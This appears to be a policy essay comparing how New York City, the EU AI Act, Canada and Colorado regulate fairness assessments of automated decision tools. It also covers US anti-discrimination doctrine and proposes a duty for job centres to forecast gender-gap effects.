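A job centre can forecast how a new rule will affect women and men, but a centre that doesn't want to know the effects can skip the forecast unless the law requires it. None of the best-known rules on automated decisions requires such a forecast. New York City requires employers to commission audits of their hiring tools, and Canada requires federal agencies to fill in a questionnaire before they automate decisions. The EU and Colorado have passed laws whose relevant parts don't apply yet.

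| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Measured disparity | Description of risks | Quantitative forecast of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's bias audit | In force | Yes, in selections or scores | No | No |
| Article 27 of the EU's AI Act | Applies from December 2027 | No | Yes | No |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | In force | No | Yes, through a scored questionnaire | No |
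| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | No | Only known risks, which developers report to users | No |

### New York: a ratio from past applicants

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or selects people for jobs and promotions. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it in the past year. The method is in *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York, described here as the text stood in November 2025. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate $s_g$ for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. Dividing each rate by the highest one gives the impact ratio:

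$$\text{impact ratio}_g=\frac{s_g}{\max_h s_h}$$

In the city's worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, so the ratio for women is 0.98. The lowest ratio is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selects 7 of only 17 women in that category, and selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, but they must still publish its number of applicants and selection rate. The law firm Paul Hastings points out in *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules* that this is enough to calculate the ratio.

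The test resembles statistical parity. It has no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool unless another discrimination law prevented it.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of people in each category who score above the overall median. This comparison can conceal the effect of the employer's decision rule. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

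Employers must first look to historical data from the tool's use. Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), they may sometimes use test data or other employers' records instead. In the worked example, an employer that wants to start using a tool relies on data that the vendor collected from several companies. The audit comes before the employer first uses the tool, but it describes other employers' past selections and does not cover what happened to applicants afterwards.

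New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a single citywide study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. It doesn't require each employer to forecast anything.

### Europe: risks without numbers

The EU's AI Act comes closer, because organisations will have to consider future harm to particular groups before they use a system. The duty, set out in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, if they use AI for most of the purposes that the Act lists as high-risk. It also applies to organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public job centre's risk score would probably count. The assessment must describe:

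- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The organisation must send the results to a regulator and update the assessment when circumstances change.

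A forecaster would need most of this information too, but the organisation doesn't have to estimate the size of any harm, compare it with the present situation or consider other policies. Suppose the job centre planned to reserve equal shares of its training places for women and men. It could write that some women with long career gaps might miss out, without having to work out that the gender gap in long-term unemployment would grow from 5.4 to 6.0 points.

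These duties were due to start in August 2026, but that July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities that already have a system by that date get until 2 August 2030 to comply. A bank that already has one is exempt unless the system's design changes significantly. The amendment also lets organisations reuse parts of the data protection assessments they already write. The EU's AI Office must produce a template, but *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint written before the postponement, reported that none existed yet.

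The amendment makes it easier to look for bias, though it doesn't require anyone to do so. Organisations may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The text specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, a feedback problem that arises when organisations retrain their models. No other party may access the data, and the organisation must delete them once it has corrected the bias. These safeguards protect privacy, but they could prevent an outside researcher from checking a forecast years later.

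Existing EU non-discrimination law may be more helpful. Weerts and colleagues argued in 2023 that this law addresses whether a system worsens existing inequality, which is much closer to prospective fairness than to a test of error rates. Under the ban on indirect discrimination, a rule that seems neutral is unlawful if it would put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A risk score with equal error rates could fail this test if caseworkers used it in a way that reduced women's employment. To defend the score, the agency would need evidence of what the score achieves and whether a less harmful rule would do as well, and a forecast could provide both.

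That makes a forecast useful in court, but someone has to bring a case first. A court normally compares how a rule treats one group with how it treats another, while prospective fairness compares the gap between groups before and after the rule is introduced. So a rule could narrow the gap between women and men and still put women at a disadvantage.

### A questionnaire in Canada and notices in Colorado

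*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment as a questionnaire made up largely of fixed-choice questions, such as whether a system affects access to services, uses sensitive personal data or leaves room for human oversight. The weighted answers add up to an impact level from I to IV, which determines what safeguards the agency must adopt.

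The level indicates how cautious an agency should be but doesn't predict how many people will gain or lose. A job centre that gives training to its highest-risk clients could answer these questions the same way as one that refuses them training, and get the same level.

Das and colleagues studied the official assessment of a tool that sorts Canadian visa applications by risk. They compared it with applicants' Reddit posts and found that it did not adequately capture the serious consequences of long waits and uncertainty. People who post on Reddit may not be typical applicants, but the example shows how a fixed questionnaire can leave out an outcome that matters to the people affected.

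Colorado came closer to a general duty to assess effects, then abandoned it. The state's 2024 law would have required impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The legislature postponed the 2024 law from February to June 2026, and the governor signed a replacement in May, before the original took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a legal challenge by x.AI could also delay the new law.

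The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care and public benefits. Organisations must tell people that they use it. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the technology's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a person with the authority to change it. This would help people whose files contain errors. But each person sees only their own case, so these notices wouldn't show whether a gap between groups had grown.

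### Using sex or race in the decision rule

The law may forbid a rule that a forecast supports. The previous section considered a rule that would close the job centre's gender gap by giving training to 35% of women and 5% of men. In the United States, this would be disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a trait such as sex or race. A government agency needs an unusually strong justification for classifying people by sex, and an even stronger one for classifying them by race. Since 1991, federal law has also forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, according to race or sex, even if separate cut-offs are forecast to reduce inequality.

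Keswani and Celis, in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, connect this to two views of what discrimination law is for. The anti-classification view holds that decision-makers should ignore traits such as race, while the anti-subordination view holds that they should dismantle existing hierarchies, even if this means taking race into account. Keswani and Celis argue that most fairness methods follow the first view and, like it, neglect what happens over time. They cite a study of California, which replaced race-based university admissions with guaranteed places for the top students in each district. The study suggests that the change reduced how many degrees under-represented minority students earned and lowered their later wages.

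The law still allows forecasts. An agency can use data on sex to predict the effects of several rules, then choose one that ignores sex when deciding about individuals. A rule that gives places by need ignores sex but still narrows the job centre's gender gap.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a discrimination case. But the Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to offer everyone a fair opportunity. An employer that forecasts a test's effects before using it is therefore legally safer than one that sees the results and then discards them.

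Disparate impact is a separate legal claim against neutral rules that disproportionately harm a group without adequate justification. It gives employers a reason to anticipate such harm, but the federal government has retreated from enforcing it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give these cases low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close its pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Workers can still sue employers themselves, because the ban on disparate impact in employment is in a statute, which an executive order can't repeal. States also have their own laws, and Colorado's new act confirms that organisations can be liable under state discrimination law for decisions that an automated system influenced.

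Without federal enforcement, an American employer may have little to gain from a written forecast. If the forecast predicts that a hiring tool will harm one group and the employer uses the tool anyway, the forecast could become evidence against the employer. A legal duty to forecast would prevent employers from choosing to stay ignorant, but lawmakers might have to give some legal protection to those that act on what they find.

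### Could a regulator enforce it?

New York City has struggled to enforce even a law based on a simple ratio. The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

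A forecast gives organisations more ways to mislead a regulator, because they can choose assumptions that make them look good. The job centre could publish its forecast of a 4.4-point gender gap and leave out the forecast of 5.1 points, which assumes that some caseworkers ignore the rule and that training helps less. It could also make equal shares look harmless by comparing them with no training at all.

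Bank regulators deal with a similar problem by setting the scenarios themselves. In a stress test, the regulator describes a severe recession and each bank estimates its losses. A regulator of job centres could likewise choose the outcome to be forecast and the starting point, and require every forecast to include a few unfavourable assumptions. If the centre also had to publish its method, a trade union or a researcher could repeat the calculation with different figures. An agency could still leave out a policy it didn't want to pay for, unless the regulator could add alternatives to the forecast.

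Missing data may be a bigger obstacle. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that many New York employers don't record applicants' race and gender, so they lack the data even for a historical audit. Colorado's new law requires organisations to keep only the records needed to show compliance, such as software versions, for three years. It doesn't require a file that links each person's group, score, decision and later outcome. In the EU, bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask regulators for documents that organisations keep under the AI Act, but they can't obtain outcome data that nobody had to collect.

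A law could require that file. Public employment services already record who gets training and who leaves unemployment, so the extra work might be modest for them. It would be harder for an employer, which rarely knows what happens to the people it rejects. The employer could still record whom it interviewed and hired, and a government statistics office could study the later employment of the applicants it rejected.

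Cost is the most reasonable objection from small organisations. A town with one job centre can't run a study like the Swiss researchers', and many larger organisations wouldn't know how to begin. According to a summary by the EU's asylum agency, EUAA (2025), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed developers, users and experts and found that many people working with high-risk AI didn't know how to assess risks to rights systematically. Some help is available. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes elements for a model template, and ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* sets out a five-phase process for public authorities.

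Small organisations also don't need to estimate everything themselves. A national agency could estimate the effects of training once and share the results. Each centre would then add its own client numbers and decision rule, and could do the remaining arithmetic in a spreadsheet. Article 27 already lets organisations rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, but it can be difficult to decide which cases are similar. Courts in Wisconsin and Utah used the same risk score, but the judges in Utah were much stricter to begin with. So each centre would at least have to describe how its staff make decisions.

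The remaining objection is that a regulator can't easily punish a wrong forecast. An honest forecast can fail because employers stop hiring or staff ignore a score. If the law fined agencies for such errors, they would publish ranges so wide that no result could fall outside them. The law could more sensibly penalise failures an agency can control, such as hiding an assumption, not keeping the required records or missing the date for checking the results. An agency whose forecast turned out wrong would have to explain why and reconsider the policy.

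### What a usable duty would contain

The required document could be short. The table shows what the job centre might write if it wanted to reserve its training places for people with long career gaps.

| Required information | The job centre's entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome and groups | Share of women and of men who stay unemployed for 12 months |
| Starting point | 45.2% of women and 39.8% of men, a gap of 5.4 points |
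| Decision rule | Places for 20% of clients, drawn by lot among people with long gaps; caseworkers must record the reason for any exception |
| Alternatives considered | The present policy; equal shares for women and men |
| Assumptions | Between half and all of the caseworkers follow the rule; training lowers the risk of people with long gaps by 10 to 20 points; the mix of clients stays the same |
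| Forecast | A gender gap of 4.4 to 5.1 points, and total long-term unemployment of 41.0% to 42.3% |
| Dates for checking | After three months for who gets places, and after two years for unemployment |
| When to reconsider | If less than 75% of places go to people with long gaps, or if the gender gap is wider than in centres that kept the old policy |

Both checks are necessary. Suppose the centre has 4,000 clients a year, half of them women. Chance could move the measured gender gap by about three points either way, so the centre couldn't tell a gap of 4.4 points from one of 5.4. A regulator would have to combine results from many centres to detect that difference. But this centre would hand out 800 training places, and the share going to people with long gaps should rise from 50% to between 75% and 100%. Anyone with the records could see within months whether it had.

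The regulator should choose at least some of the groups, so that a centre can't leave out a pair with a larger gap, such as citizens and foreigners in Switzerland.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what triggers the duty. New York's law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and PYMNTS reports that some employers claim theirs do neither. The city has a similar problem with its own agencies, which self-report their AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A duty that applied to any major change in how an agency allocates training, with or without software, would avoid arguments about what counts as AI. It would also cover new instructions to caseworkers, which can widen a gap as easily as a risk score can.
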